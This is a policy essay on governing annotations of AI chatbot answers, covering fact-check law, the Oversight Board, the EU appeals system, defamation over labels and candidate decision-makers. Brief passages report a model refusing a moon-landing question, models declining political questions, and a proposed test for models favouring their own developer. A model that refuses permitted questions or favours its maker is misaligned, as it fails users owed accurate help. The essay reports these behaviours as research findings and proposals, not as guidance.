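India tried to give official fact-checks legal force without ordering anyone to display them. Under rules issued in April 2023, platforms had to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing information about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit had found "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left such a post up risked losing its legal protection from lawsuits over users' content. The government said platforms could still leave the post up with a disclaimer and defend themselves in court, but few companies would take that risk for a user's post.

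The comedian Kunal Kamra and several press organisations challenged the rule. In January 2024, two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed over whether it was constitutional. The government appointed its unit that March, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later. In September a third judge in Bombay, A. S. Chandurkar, broke the tie and found the rule unconstitutional. He held that it restricted speech on grounds the constitution doesn't allow, that its key words were too vague, and that it made the government the judge of claims about itself.

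The ruling left the government free to check facts. Its press office still publishes verdicts on rumours, including many about fake job adverts and invented benefit schemes, which platforms may use or ignore. This is useful because the government is the best source on whether a government scheme exists. The court objected to verdicts becoming a threat to anyone who carried the disputed claim.

The rule covered online intermediaries, a category that clearly includes social networks but fits chatbots less well. Officials have still applied the surrounding rules to AI. In early 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, a minister said the answer broke Indian law. The government then told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models and to label their possible errors. Two weeks later, it dropped the permission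 requirement but kept the request for labels. India's newer labelling rules for synthetic media cover the origin of images and sound, not the accuracy of a chatbot's text.

### What American law lets a government require

An American law requiring notes on AI answers would face limits that Singapore's did not. The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, a lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

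The Court showed how narrow this exception can be in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost abortions available from the state. The notice was accurate, but the Court found by five votes to four that it probably violated the First Amendment, because it concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. A separate notice for unlicensed centres failed because California had not justified the burden. The First Amendment can therefore prevent a state from forcing a company to display a statement even if it is true.

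*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) applied the argument to social media. California had required large platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that this probably forced companies to reveal opinions on contested political questions. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, and the court thought California's would fail. The state settled in early 2025 and gave up those parts of the law.

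A law requiring a general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the best chance of being upheld under these cases. The notice would be factual, hardly anyone would dispute it, and it would concern the company's own product. A legislature could address much of the objection behind New York's veto by limiting the notice to products that people use to look up facts. However, the experiments on general warnings suggest that the notice would help readers little.

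A link to the official election page on every answer about voting would help more with Statement A. The link would be short, factual and neutral. But a developer could argue that an answer to a voter's question is not advertising or a description of its service, so *Zauderer*'s easier test doesn't apply. The state would reply that the link protects the developer's customers from a known defect in the product. The state's argument seems better, though no Supreme Court decision settles it. A duty to publish error rates on questions with official answers would be in a similar position, as long as the state didn't choose the questions to embarrass a particular company.

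A law requiring notes on "misleading" answers about immigration would almost certainly fail in court. Somebody would have to decide how to summarise the wage studies fairly, and the developer would have to display that summary whether or not it agreed. Having an independent panel write the notes might not save the law. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, even though the candidates, not the state, wrote the replies. A developer could likewise object to being forced to carry a panel's notes.

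These predictions assume that a chatbot's answers count as somebody's protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do. If higher courts ruled that the answers are not protected, states could regulate wrong answers more like faulty products. But states would also have more freedom to punish answers that officials merely disliked, so users would not clearly benefit.

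American governments can avoid the constitutional problem by publishing corrections under their own names. An election office may announce that a chatbot is giving voters the wrong deadline and send the developer the right one. The developer can display the correction next to the chatbot's answer. If the developer refuses, a browser tool the voter installed can show the correction instead.

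## Appeals, oversight boards and liability for wrong annotations

Election offices also make mistakes. If one published the wrong deadline, a browser tool that showed its notice beside a correct chatbot answer would wrongly flag that answer. Every annotator will sometimes get things wrong, so people harmed by its errors need somewhere to complain and someone who must respond.

### Who has a complaint

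If someone attaches a false note to a chatbot's correct answer about a ballot deadline, the developer will want the note removed. But removal won't inform a voter who believed the note and has already closed the page, and that voter needs to hear about the mistake before election day.

A missing note or a wrong one can harm the person an answer is about. When Meta's AI falsely linked Robby Starbuck to the Capitol riot, he needed someone to flag the claim. If a chatbot correctly reports that a court acquitted someone, a note disputing the acquittal could do similar damage. People harmed in either way may want compensation as well as a correction.

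When an annotator misses an error, readers seldom complain, because they don't know that anything is missing. The public can ask the annotator to publish how many errors it misses, but no single reader has an obvious case to bring.

Existing appeals mostly serve the person whose post was annotated. On Meta's platforms, that person can contest a fact-checker's rating but not a community note, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Meta told the Board it might let users request more ratings of a note. X already has a similar process, which returns the dispute to the crowd that approved the note. If the note is about a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, the person who posted the screenshot can appeal, but the chatbot's developer and the misled reader have no equivalent right.

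### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to give people a way to appeal outside the company. Meta chose the Board's first four co-chairs in 2020, and they picked the other founding members together with the company. Since then the Board has selected its own candidates, whom the trustees formally appoint. Members serve three-year terms. The trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide cases.

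Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which pays the members and staff. The members' pay is not public, but early press reports put it at six figures in dollars for about 15 hours a week. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has contributed. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records a further $30 million, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the latest payment at $13 million.

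Users can ask the Oversight Board to review Meta's decision to remove a post. Since April 2021, they can also ask it to review a decision to leave one up (Reuters, *Factbox*, 2021). Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on the post (Oversight Board, *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*). The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta doesn't have to adopt these recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

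In 2024 the Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. It gave no reversal rate for the year, but 31 of the 65 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses its original decision after learning that the Board has selected the case. In 2021, the Board's first year of decisions, it overturned Meta in 14 of 20 cases. The Board chooses cases that look difficult or doubtful, so these figures don't measure how often Meta is wrong.

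With so few decisions, the Board's influence depends mainly on its recommendations. By August 2025 it had made 317. Its annual report accounts for 315 of them:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out fully | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out partly | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 |
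| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta left it out of its response or reframed it | 26 |

The Board says that Meta has implemented, is making progress on, or reports already doing 74% of what it recommended. MediaPost's statement that Meta implemented about 75% is too generous, because the Board's figure includes unfinished work. Published information confirms full implementation for only 19% of the recommendations, or 34% if partial implementation counts.

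After a case about an altered video of President Biden, the Board urged Meta to put provenance labels on AI-made or altered content. Meta adopted the recommendation and began labelling in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users saw more than 360 million labelled items and Instagram users saw 330 million. They clicked to learn more on fewer than 2% of the labelled items on Facebook and about 4% on Instagram.

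### The Board's advice on community notes

Meta did not consult the Oversight Board before ending fact-checking in the United States, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. Meta later asked the Board the narrower question of how to decide where not to introduce community notes.

The Oversight Board responded in March 2026 with a formal opinion that neither endorsed nor opposed expansion. It advised Meta to leave out countries with repressive governments, large disinformation networks, ongoing conflicts or persistent obstacles to internet access. It also warned that two majority groups hostile to each other might agree on a note because both dislike the same minority. The bridging algorithm would treat that shared prejudice as agreement across a divide and could publish the note.

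Meta gave the Board some headline figures in confidence but no detailed data on its notes and ratings, so the Board relied mostly on research about X. The Board recommended that Meta publish data at least as detailed as X's and, every six months, send the Board its criteria for choosing countries.

In June Meta said it was "implementing in part". Meta's *Community Notes PAO* promises to consider the recommended criteria and discuss the form of the reports, but gives no date for the first one.

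Meta announced its Latin American test on 9 September 2026. The next day, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement urging Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. They also wanted Meta, before expanding, to publish data on how notes had performed in the United States, and said they had not yet received the first report on its criteria.

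The co-chairs' best argument was that Meta had told them notes and fact-checking serve distinct purposes. If they do, success at one is a poor reason to end the other. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly. The co-chairs' statement was not a formal recommendation, so the 60-day rule probably doesn't apply to it.

### What the Board can and cannot force

The Board's defenders can say that it makes Meta explain itself. Few technology companies have to tell a panel of outsiders publicly which advice they are rejecting. Meta has also changed some of its practices in response. For example, it used to remove many posts for using the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", about people it had designated as dangerous. It relaxed the rule after the Board objected, and the Board's own data team then found a 19.5% increase in widely viewed daily posts containing the word. Turner (2026), in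 *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, credits the Board with making Meta's notices more specific when Meta removes posts at a government's request. However, Turner wrote the report for Meta, which has an interest in praising the arrangement.

Critics object that Meta controls the Board's authority and funding. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026 and has signalled further cuts in the next two years. Meta has told members it may stop paying after 2028, and it has been referring fewer cases to the Board. The irrevocable trust protects members from losing this year's pay over an unwelcome ruling, but Meta can still contribute less next time.

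Meta can also delay acting on the Oversight Board's requests. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well it protects elections, and four years later the Board was still asking (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had published totals, such as how many accounts it removed, but no figures showing how many harmful posts it missed or how many legitimate ones it took down.

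The Board therefore meets most of Bovens's definition of accountability when it rules on a post, because it can question Meta, pass judgement and require a change. On systems and policies, it can demand a public answer, but Meta faces no penalty beyond criticism. Users cannot bring it complaints about individual community notes, so it influences notes almost entirely through its weaker powers over systems and policies.

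### Has the Board moved into AI?

Meta's Oversight Board has begun to study AI, but it has no authority over chatbot answers. In July 2026 it published research in which it prompted ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and warned that leading models might restrict users' free expression. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board. The Board is also preparing guidance on chatbots for teenagers, and has ruled on a post that used AI to fake a celebrity's endorsement.

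That ruling concerned a user's post, whereas a voter who receives Statement A, the wrong ballot deadline, from a chatbot has no post to appeal. The Board would like to oversee other companies, but Meta has so far declined to move forward, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. Even if Meta agreed, an AI developer would have to voluntarily agree to follow the Board's rulings.

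### The European route

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small firms, to let users complain for free for at least six months after a moderation decision. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, without the platform's permission. The body can't bind the platform, but the platform must engage with it in good faith.

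Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), certified one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, in September 2024, and the Oversight Board's trust gave it a one-time startup grant. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest, YouTube and Google Maps, but not X or any chatbot. Its reviewers apply each platform's own rules, with some attention to human rights, so they are better placed to find that Meta misapplied its definition of "misleading" than that the definition is bad.

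Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Its reviewers examined the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59%. In another 7,378 cases, 72% of all its decisions, the platform didn't send the content and the centre found for the user by default. These defaults show that platforms often failed to cooperate, but not that the original decisions were wrong.

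Complaints about misinformation succeeded less often than most. Reviewers overturned 96 of 310 decisions (31%) to leave up content that users had reported as misinformation, compared with 63% of decisions to leave up content of any kind. Platforms' rules forbid only some kinds of misinformation, so a reviewer may agree that a post is false and still have no grounds to overturn the platform's decision.

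Winning a dispute may not change anything either. Three civil society groups won about two thirds of more than 1,000 disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, mostly over hate speech, but the centre knew of only a handful in which the platform acted on its decision. In another case, it ruled against TikTok over a news video about the war in Ukraine that had an AI-made voiceover, and the video was still online in mid-April. Decisions took 65 days on average, so a voter given the wrong ballot deadline would get an answer long after the count.

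The Digital Services Act's out-of-court dispute system covers only some labels. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* lists removals, lost advertising income, suspended accounts and decisions to leave content online among the matters users can dispute. The law also covers restrictions on a post's visibility, and since March 2026 Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about warning screens and reduced reach. Users should therefore be able to dispute a fact-checker's False rating where it leads Meta to show the post to fewer people. A community note on Meta's platforms doesn't reduce a post's reach, so the post's author would struggle to argue that it is a restriction. Notes are therefore harder to contest than False ratings, although readers may find them just as persuasive.

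Standalone chatbots are further outside the EU's appeals system. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It also designated Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The rights to an internal complaint and an outside review apply to platforms, not search engines. OpenAI now has to assess and reduce some of the wider risks of ChatGPT's search function, but a European who gets a false answer from it can't take that answer to a dispute body.

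### Suing over a label

Someone with no right of appeal can still sue. American courts have usually rejected defamation claims over fact-check labels because the plaintiff has to identify a false statement of fact. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that calling a statement an opinion does not automatically protect it, but that a plaintiff needs a statement that can be proved false.

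The television journalist John Stossel sued Facebook, now Meta, and the fact-checker Science Feedback in 2021 over labels that described one of his videos about climate change as "missing context" and another as "partly false". The "missing context" label linked to a page that criticised the claim that poor management, not climate change, causes forest fires. Stossel said he had never made that claim and had acknowledged in the video that climate change played a part.

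In *Stossel v. Meta*, Meta's lawyers argued that the labels were protected opinion. The company's critics attacked this argument because Meta had presented the same labels to readers as the result of fact-checking. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in October 2022, finding that the labels and the linked explanations expressed opinions and contained no provably false statement that defamed Stossel.

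The ruling makes sense for a phrase such as "missing context". Every short video leaves something out, and people can reasonably disagree about which omissions matter. A fact-checker that put the same label on Statement B, the claim that immigration lowers native workers' wages, would be making a similar judgement. But Stossel's complaint about the attributed claim was more concrete, because whether he made that claim is a question of fact. An annotator that misstates a claim before rebutting it can do real damage without giving a false rating.

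Consortium News, an independent website that often criticises American foreign policy, sued NewsGuard and the US government in 2023. NewsGuard had objected to six of the site's articles, mostly about Ukraine, but its warning appeared beside all of the more than 20,000 articles in the site's archive. The site argued that this defamed its other work, and that NewsGuard was acting for the government because NewsGuard had a Pentagon contract. NewsGuard later made nearly the opposite complaint about its own relationship with the government, that the FTC was punishing it.

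A federal judge in New York dismissed *Consortium News v. NewsGuard* in March 2025. To win on defamation, Consortium News had to show "actual malice", meaning that NewsGuard knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. This demanding test protects honest annotators who make mistakes, but it leaves a website with little recourse when a rating based on a few articles is attached to everything it publishes.

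Courts do not protect every label. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2023), Malwarebytes' security software had flagged programs from its competitor Enigma as "malicious" and "threats". A federal appeals court held 2–1 that those words could be statements of fact under false advertising law, while "potentially unwanted" was an opinion. An AI developer that labelled a rival's chatbot "unsafe" might face a similar claim, especially if the developer had tests that could prove the label wrong.

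Fact-checkers have had less protection under German law. In 2020 a court in Karlsruhe ordered the fact-checker Correctiv to stop using a "partly false" label on an article by the magazine *Tichys Einblick*. The article reported on an open letter about climate change, and Correctiv was objecting to the letter. The court thought Facebook users would take the label as a verdict on the magazine's reporting. It decided the case under unfair competition law, so the magazine did not need to prove defamation. Correctiv remained free to criticise the letter. Similar care about what a label refers to would have helped Stossel.

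American law gives annotators an incentive to be vague, because a precise statement about what someone did can lead to a lawsuit, while a label such as "missing context" is safe. Yet precise notes help readers most and are the easiest to correct.

### Own words and other people's words

Liability also depends on who wrote the annotation. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, American courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a volunteer writes a defamatory community note, the person it describes can sue the volunteer, but a suit against the platform will probably fail. The volunteer may be hard to identify and unable to pay damages.

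The protection does not cover a service's own words. A platform that writes a label has to defend it on other grounds, such as truth or opinion. Notes that a platform's software drafts or selects fall between the platform's own words and those it hosts for others. X could argue that it merely hosts notes by volunteers and outside AI writers. That would be harder to argue for notes from its own AI writers, which supplied about half of those it displayed in June 2026. X's defence would be that human raters approved the notes, but their approval does not make them the authors.

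Meta has avoided this question so far. It told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to let AI systems submit notes. People may use AI to help write a note, but a person must submit it and counts as its author. Meta can therefore question that person about a false note, although readers do not see the person's name.

Chatbot answers raise the same problem. A false accusation that appears in no source is hard to attribute to anyone but the developer, even if the developer argues that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. Courts have not settled how far Section 230 protects such answers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on other grounds, relying partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong and on the fact that the journalist had not believed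 the claim. Generic warnings that do little for readers may therefore still protect a developer from liability.

### A false note on a correct answer

Suppose a state has just changed its law so that postal ballots must arrive before the polls close. A chatbot gives Statement A, which reflects the old rule, and the developer corrects it. The day before the election, someone posts the corrected answer on a social network. An AI note writer finds last year's news coverage and drafts a note: "This is wrong. Ballots count if you post them by election day."

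The link works, and raters in both camps remember the old rule because it was in force for years, so they approve the note. It then appears beside the answer. A voter who sees it mails a ballot on election day, and the ballot arrives too late. The note disappears only after the election, once raters have noticed the error.

| Party | What it did | What it can say |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Corrected the chatbot | The answer was right, and somebody else added the note |
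| Operator of the AI note writer | Submitted the draft | The draft cited a real source, and people approved it |
| Raters | Marked the note helpful | Each gave one honest rating among many |
| Host platform | Calculated the score and displayed the note | The software followed published rules, and somebody else wrote the note |

Each reply is fairly reasonable, but together they leave nobody accountable to the voter. The note did not defame the voter, so the cases about labels don't help. Laws against deceiving voters generally require intent, and everyone here was sincere. American courts have also been reluctant to make publishers pay for honest errors that readers rely on. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher had no duty to check the accuracy of a guide to wild mushrooms, even though two people who used it to choose mushrooms needed liver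 transplants. A lost vote is a serious harm, but it has no obvious price, and few lawyers would take the case.

The developer has little more recourse. To recover damages for a false attack on its product, it would normally have to prove a specific financial loss and something close to actual malice. An old news story is evidence of carelessness at most. The Oversight Board doesn't take appeals about notes. The European bodies don't clearly cover notes that leave a post's reach unchanged, and they wouldn't help an American voter anyway.

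If the host platform also runs the AI note writer, as X often does, the same company writes and displays the note. It can't blame an outside author, and Section 230 would give it less protection. The voter would still need a court to recognise a duty to readers, which *Winter* suggests would be difficult. In a private chat, the developer might be speaker, annotator and host. The voter would then know whom to blame but could complain only to that company.

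It makes most sense to make the platform responsible for fixing the mistake, even if others helped cause it, because the platform can remove the note and knows who saw it. When a note goes up, Meta already notifies people who reposted, commented on or rated the post, or who requested a note for it. It could also notify them, and anyone else who opened the note, when a note is removed for being wrong. A platform could also hide a note as soon as an election office showed that it contradicted current law, then ask raters to look again. This would have helped the voter in the example if the office had noticed the note that day.

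The same shortcut would be dangerous for Statement B, because a ministry that could suspend any note on immigration and wages would soon use the power against findings it disliked. Immediate suspension should therefore apply only when the official record settles the question, and the platform should publish each request so that others can check the record.

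## Who should decide: the candidate arrangements compared

Making the platform fix wrong notes leaves open who should decide what the notes say. The main candidates are the developer, the host platform, an independent professional body, a rated crowd, a public regulator, a randomly chosen panel of citizens, and the user. Several could share the work, but it helps to first consider what each could justify alone.

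### The developer

The argument for letting the developer decide is that it can usually read the private answers an annotator has to check. It can also retrain the model to stop an error from recurring, which outsiders can't do. And it has a reason to do both, because customers leave a chatbot that misleads them.

The claim about customers is the doubtful part, because they can punish only the errors they notice. A voter who posts a ballot too late because of Statement A may never learn that it didn't count. A user who already believed Statement B, that immigration lowers native workers' wages, may like the chatbot better for agreeing. Defenders can reply that researchers catch what customers miss. Forethought suggests swapping the organisation named in otherwise identical questions to see whether a model favours its own developer. That would expose some favouritism, but only on subjects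 somebody thinks to test. Selection is the easiest part to capture, because the developer holds the logs and can leave its chatbot's worst subjects unexamined.

Developers are also starting to govern themselves jointly, through a national structure that VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*. According to Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which will coordinate pre-release safety testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Austin points out that the new authority would have no such overseer. A joint body for annotation would stop one company from ending the work alone, but its members would still share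 an interest in lenient rules, much like the industries Stigler described.

### The host platform

A note helps only the readers who see it, and the host platform controls what they see. If the platform also has no stake in whether a particular chatbot is right, it can annotate effectively and fairly, so it should decide.

Platforms often have a stake in how notes judge AI outputs. X and Grok share an owner, and in a private chat the developer is usually also the host. A platform could address this by applying the same rules to its own chatbot as to others and publishing the data, so that outsiders could detect favouritism. That is a reasonable safeguard for public posts, but even when a platform publishes its data, as X does, its owner can still change the rules for every note. Display is even easier to manipulate, because moving notes behind an extra click effectively hides them without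 changing any verdict.

### A professional body or a rated crowd

The case for professionals is that checking a claim takes skill and time, that people whose careers depend on being right will use both well, and that an independent body can do so without favouring anyone. Critics can question that independence, since many fact-checkers came to depend on Meta's money and newsrooms employ few Republicans. The best reply is that these are faults of particular organisations, not of expertise. A levy on all developers could replace one company's payments, and the body could recruit from both parties. This answer is incomplete, though, because somebody must set the levy and choose the recruiters. Appointments are the easiest part to capture, and whoever makes them also influences which claims get checked.

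Supporters of a rated crowd argue that many people won't accept a verdict from the other political camp, but that raters who usually disagree seldom both approve of a note unless it is accurate. They conclude that a note approved by such raters deserves to appear, whoever wrote it. The weak step is treating a lack of agreement as a reason to show nothing, as happened with the Los Angeles election rumour. The reply that such notes would persuade few people is reasonable for Statement B, but not for Statement A. The verdict is the part of this arrangement that a faction can capture most easily, and it needs only to withhold approval to do so.

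### A public regulator

Abiri makes the strongest argument for a regulator. Whoever sets the terms on which a whole society gets information exercises public power, and public power needs authorisation from a political community. A company can't give itself that authorisation, so public institutions should write the rules.

A critic can accept all this and still doubt that a regulator represents the public rather than the party in office. Singapore's ministers can order notes on their opponents' claims, but opponents have no such power over ministers' claims. Austin describes a vaguer kind of control in the United States. In late September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that appeared to approve their meetings on safety standards. The next morning, the FTC's chairman revealed an investigation into several signatories. Officials can now tolerate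 the cooperation they like and threaten the rest, even though no legislature has written a rule.

Abiri's proposals suggest an answer: public bodies could set duties and leave the verdicts to others. He wants binding legal limits on companies' own rulebooks, reasons given in a form the local public recognises, and impartial review of disputed decisions. A legislature could require developers to publish error rates and hear appeals without officials having to rule on immigration and wages. This is a good answer, but it makes the regulator a supervisor of annotators and leaves open who the annotators are. The rules remain the easiest part to capture, because a new government can redefine "misleading" for every annotator at once.

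### A citizen panel

The argument for a panel is that summarising disputed evidence fairly takes more than expertise, that choosing members at random stops parties from packing it, and that people who hear both sides and discuss them judge better than people who vote quickly. A panel should therefore decide contested wording.

The premise that a random draw prevents steering is the most open to attack, because somebody still has to choose the questions, write the briefing and decide what happens to the result. In the trials so far, companies have mostly done this.

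In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the most detailed public consultation on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, though they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 proposed rules and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals, without discussing them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules they thought unsuitable for training, such as a duty to report crimes, which left 275 rules.

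Software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of votes. The researchers scored each rule by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They kept rules that scored at least about 0.723. A rule with equal support in both groups therefore needed roughly 85% in each.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The formula blocks the crudest form of majority rule by giving a low score to any rule that one group strongly supports and the other rejects. But it protects only minorities that the software recognises as a group. If one person in ten in each group opposes a rule, the rule scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes, even if it harms only the people who oppose it.

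Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined political questions more often.

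The public's rules called for objectivity and for showing all sides, but the researchers did not ask people which matters more when the two conflict. An annotator would need that answer for Statement B. The trial also had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had adopted one principle from the trial, on the rights of disabled people.

OpenAI kept the final decision too. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which include some of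 the subjects where annotators are most controversial.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough.

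Meta's community forums come closer to a real panel. They use Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups, questions experts, and answers a survey before and after. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who considered how chatbots should treat their users. A later forum, in November 2025, was about AI glasses and other wearables. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared its participants with a control group, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

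That same month, Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft, took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for users. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the forum's 503 participants in the United States and India favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but became more open to this if the user had to approve the final step. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* adds that academics and nonprofits checked the participants' briefings for balance, and that more companies planned to join a second forum in 2026. These outside checks are a useful protection, but none of the companies promised to do what participants wanted. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, presents Meta's forums as a source of feedback.

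Supporters of panels can reply that somebody else should convene them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, to consider how fast AI should advance. Independence from the companies would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assembly without legal power would still have to persuade the companies to follow its advice.

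No trial has asked citizens to approve notes on chatbot answers. A panel would be far too slow to approve each note individually, but it could agree on standard wording for a recurring claim such as Statement B and review it each year. The agenda would be the easiest part to capture, because a convenor who asked only about workers who lost pay could get a biased note from a fair panel.

### The user's choice

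The last candidate is the person reading the answer. Middleware is an independent service that sits between a platform and its users and filters or labels what they see. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, made the case for it in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021). Large platforms can amplify or silence voices on a scale that could change an election. Fukuyama thinks neither companies nor governments can legitimately use such power against speech they consider harmful. He thinks users should choose among competing services, so that no single organisation holds that power. In Stanford HAI's *Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online*, he names NewsGuard as an example he would like to see more of.

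Competition may spread power without improving what people believe. Tech Policy Press' *Progress Toward Re-Architecting Social Media to Serve Society* reports researcher Kate Starbird's concern that a choice of filters could make echo chambers worse, a risk Fukuyama acknowledged. Her concern gains support from the experiments in which most liberals and most conservatives chose a chatbot that searched outlets on their own side. In his reply to other critics, also titled *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama argues that they overlook how illegitimate the alternatives are, and that middleware is the most politically realistic option. His argument is persuasive for Statement B, where people may reasonably prefer different summaries, but much weaker for Statement A, because nobody benefits from choosing a service with the wrong ballot deadline.

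Middleware also has practical problems. Keller's *The Future of Platform Power*, an essay from the same exchange, lists four: processing huge amounts of platform data, finding a way to pay for the service, covering the cost of checking content, and protecting the privacy of users' friends. The privacy problem is smaller for chatbots, since a private chat normally has only one human participant, who can consent. But the service still has to read every answer, and a developer can refuse to give it access.

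Bluesky has the largest working test of outside labelling. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* that the company's own labels apply to everyone by default, whereas people have to seek out the others, which limits their reach. Much of the work can also stay with the company, as it has in a related scheme for confirming that accounts are authentic. By the end of 2025, when Bluesky had 41 million users, 21 outside organisations had verified 777 accounts and Bluesky itself had verified 3,567 (Bluesky, 2026). *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether outside services that choose which posts people see could match the big platforms at scale.

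User choice doesn't keep governments out either. Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky also runs labelling services for particular countries, to comply with local law, which users there can't adjust. In 2025 the services for Germany, Turkey and Brazil issued 115 labels, all of which hid or took down posts or accounts. The default is therefore the easiest part of this arrangement to capture, by the owner or by a state that can give the owner orders.

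Forethought suggests a compromise in its sketch of a tool that would rate speakers' reliability. On controversial subjects, users could specify which sources they trust. An annotator could similarly give everyone the official ballot deadline but let readers choose whose summary of the wage studies they see first.

### Safeguards that any arrangement can add

Some protections would help whoever decides, though each has a price.

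| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies for rules, selection and verdicts | One captured office controls a case from start to finish | Speed, because every handover takes time |
| Fixed funding and staggered terms | A funder punishes unwelcome notes, or a new government replaces everyone | Accuracy, if poor performers keep their money and jobs |
| Open data and methods | Secret changes to particular verdicts | Coverage, because private chats must stay out of the files |
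| Random audits of unflagged outputs | Biased selection and hidden missed cases | Coverage, because reviewers spend most of their time on sound answers |
| Published error rates by political direction | Unequal treatment by notes that are all correct | Accuracy, if annotators start balancing their flags |
| A duty to correct | Wrong notes that stay up, or that readers never hear were wrong | Coverage, if annotators avoid difficult claims |

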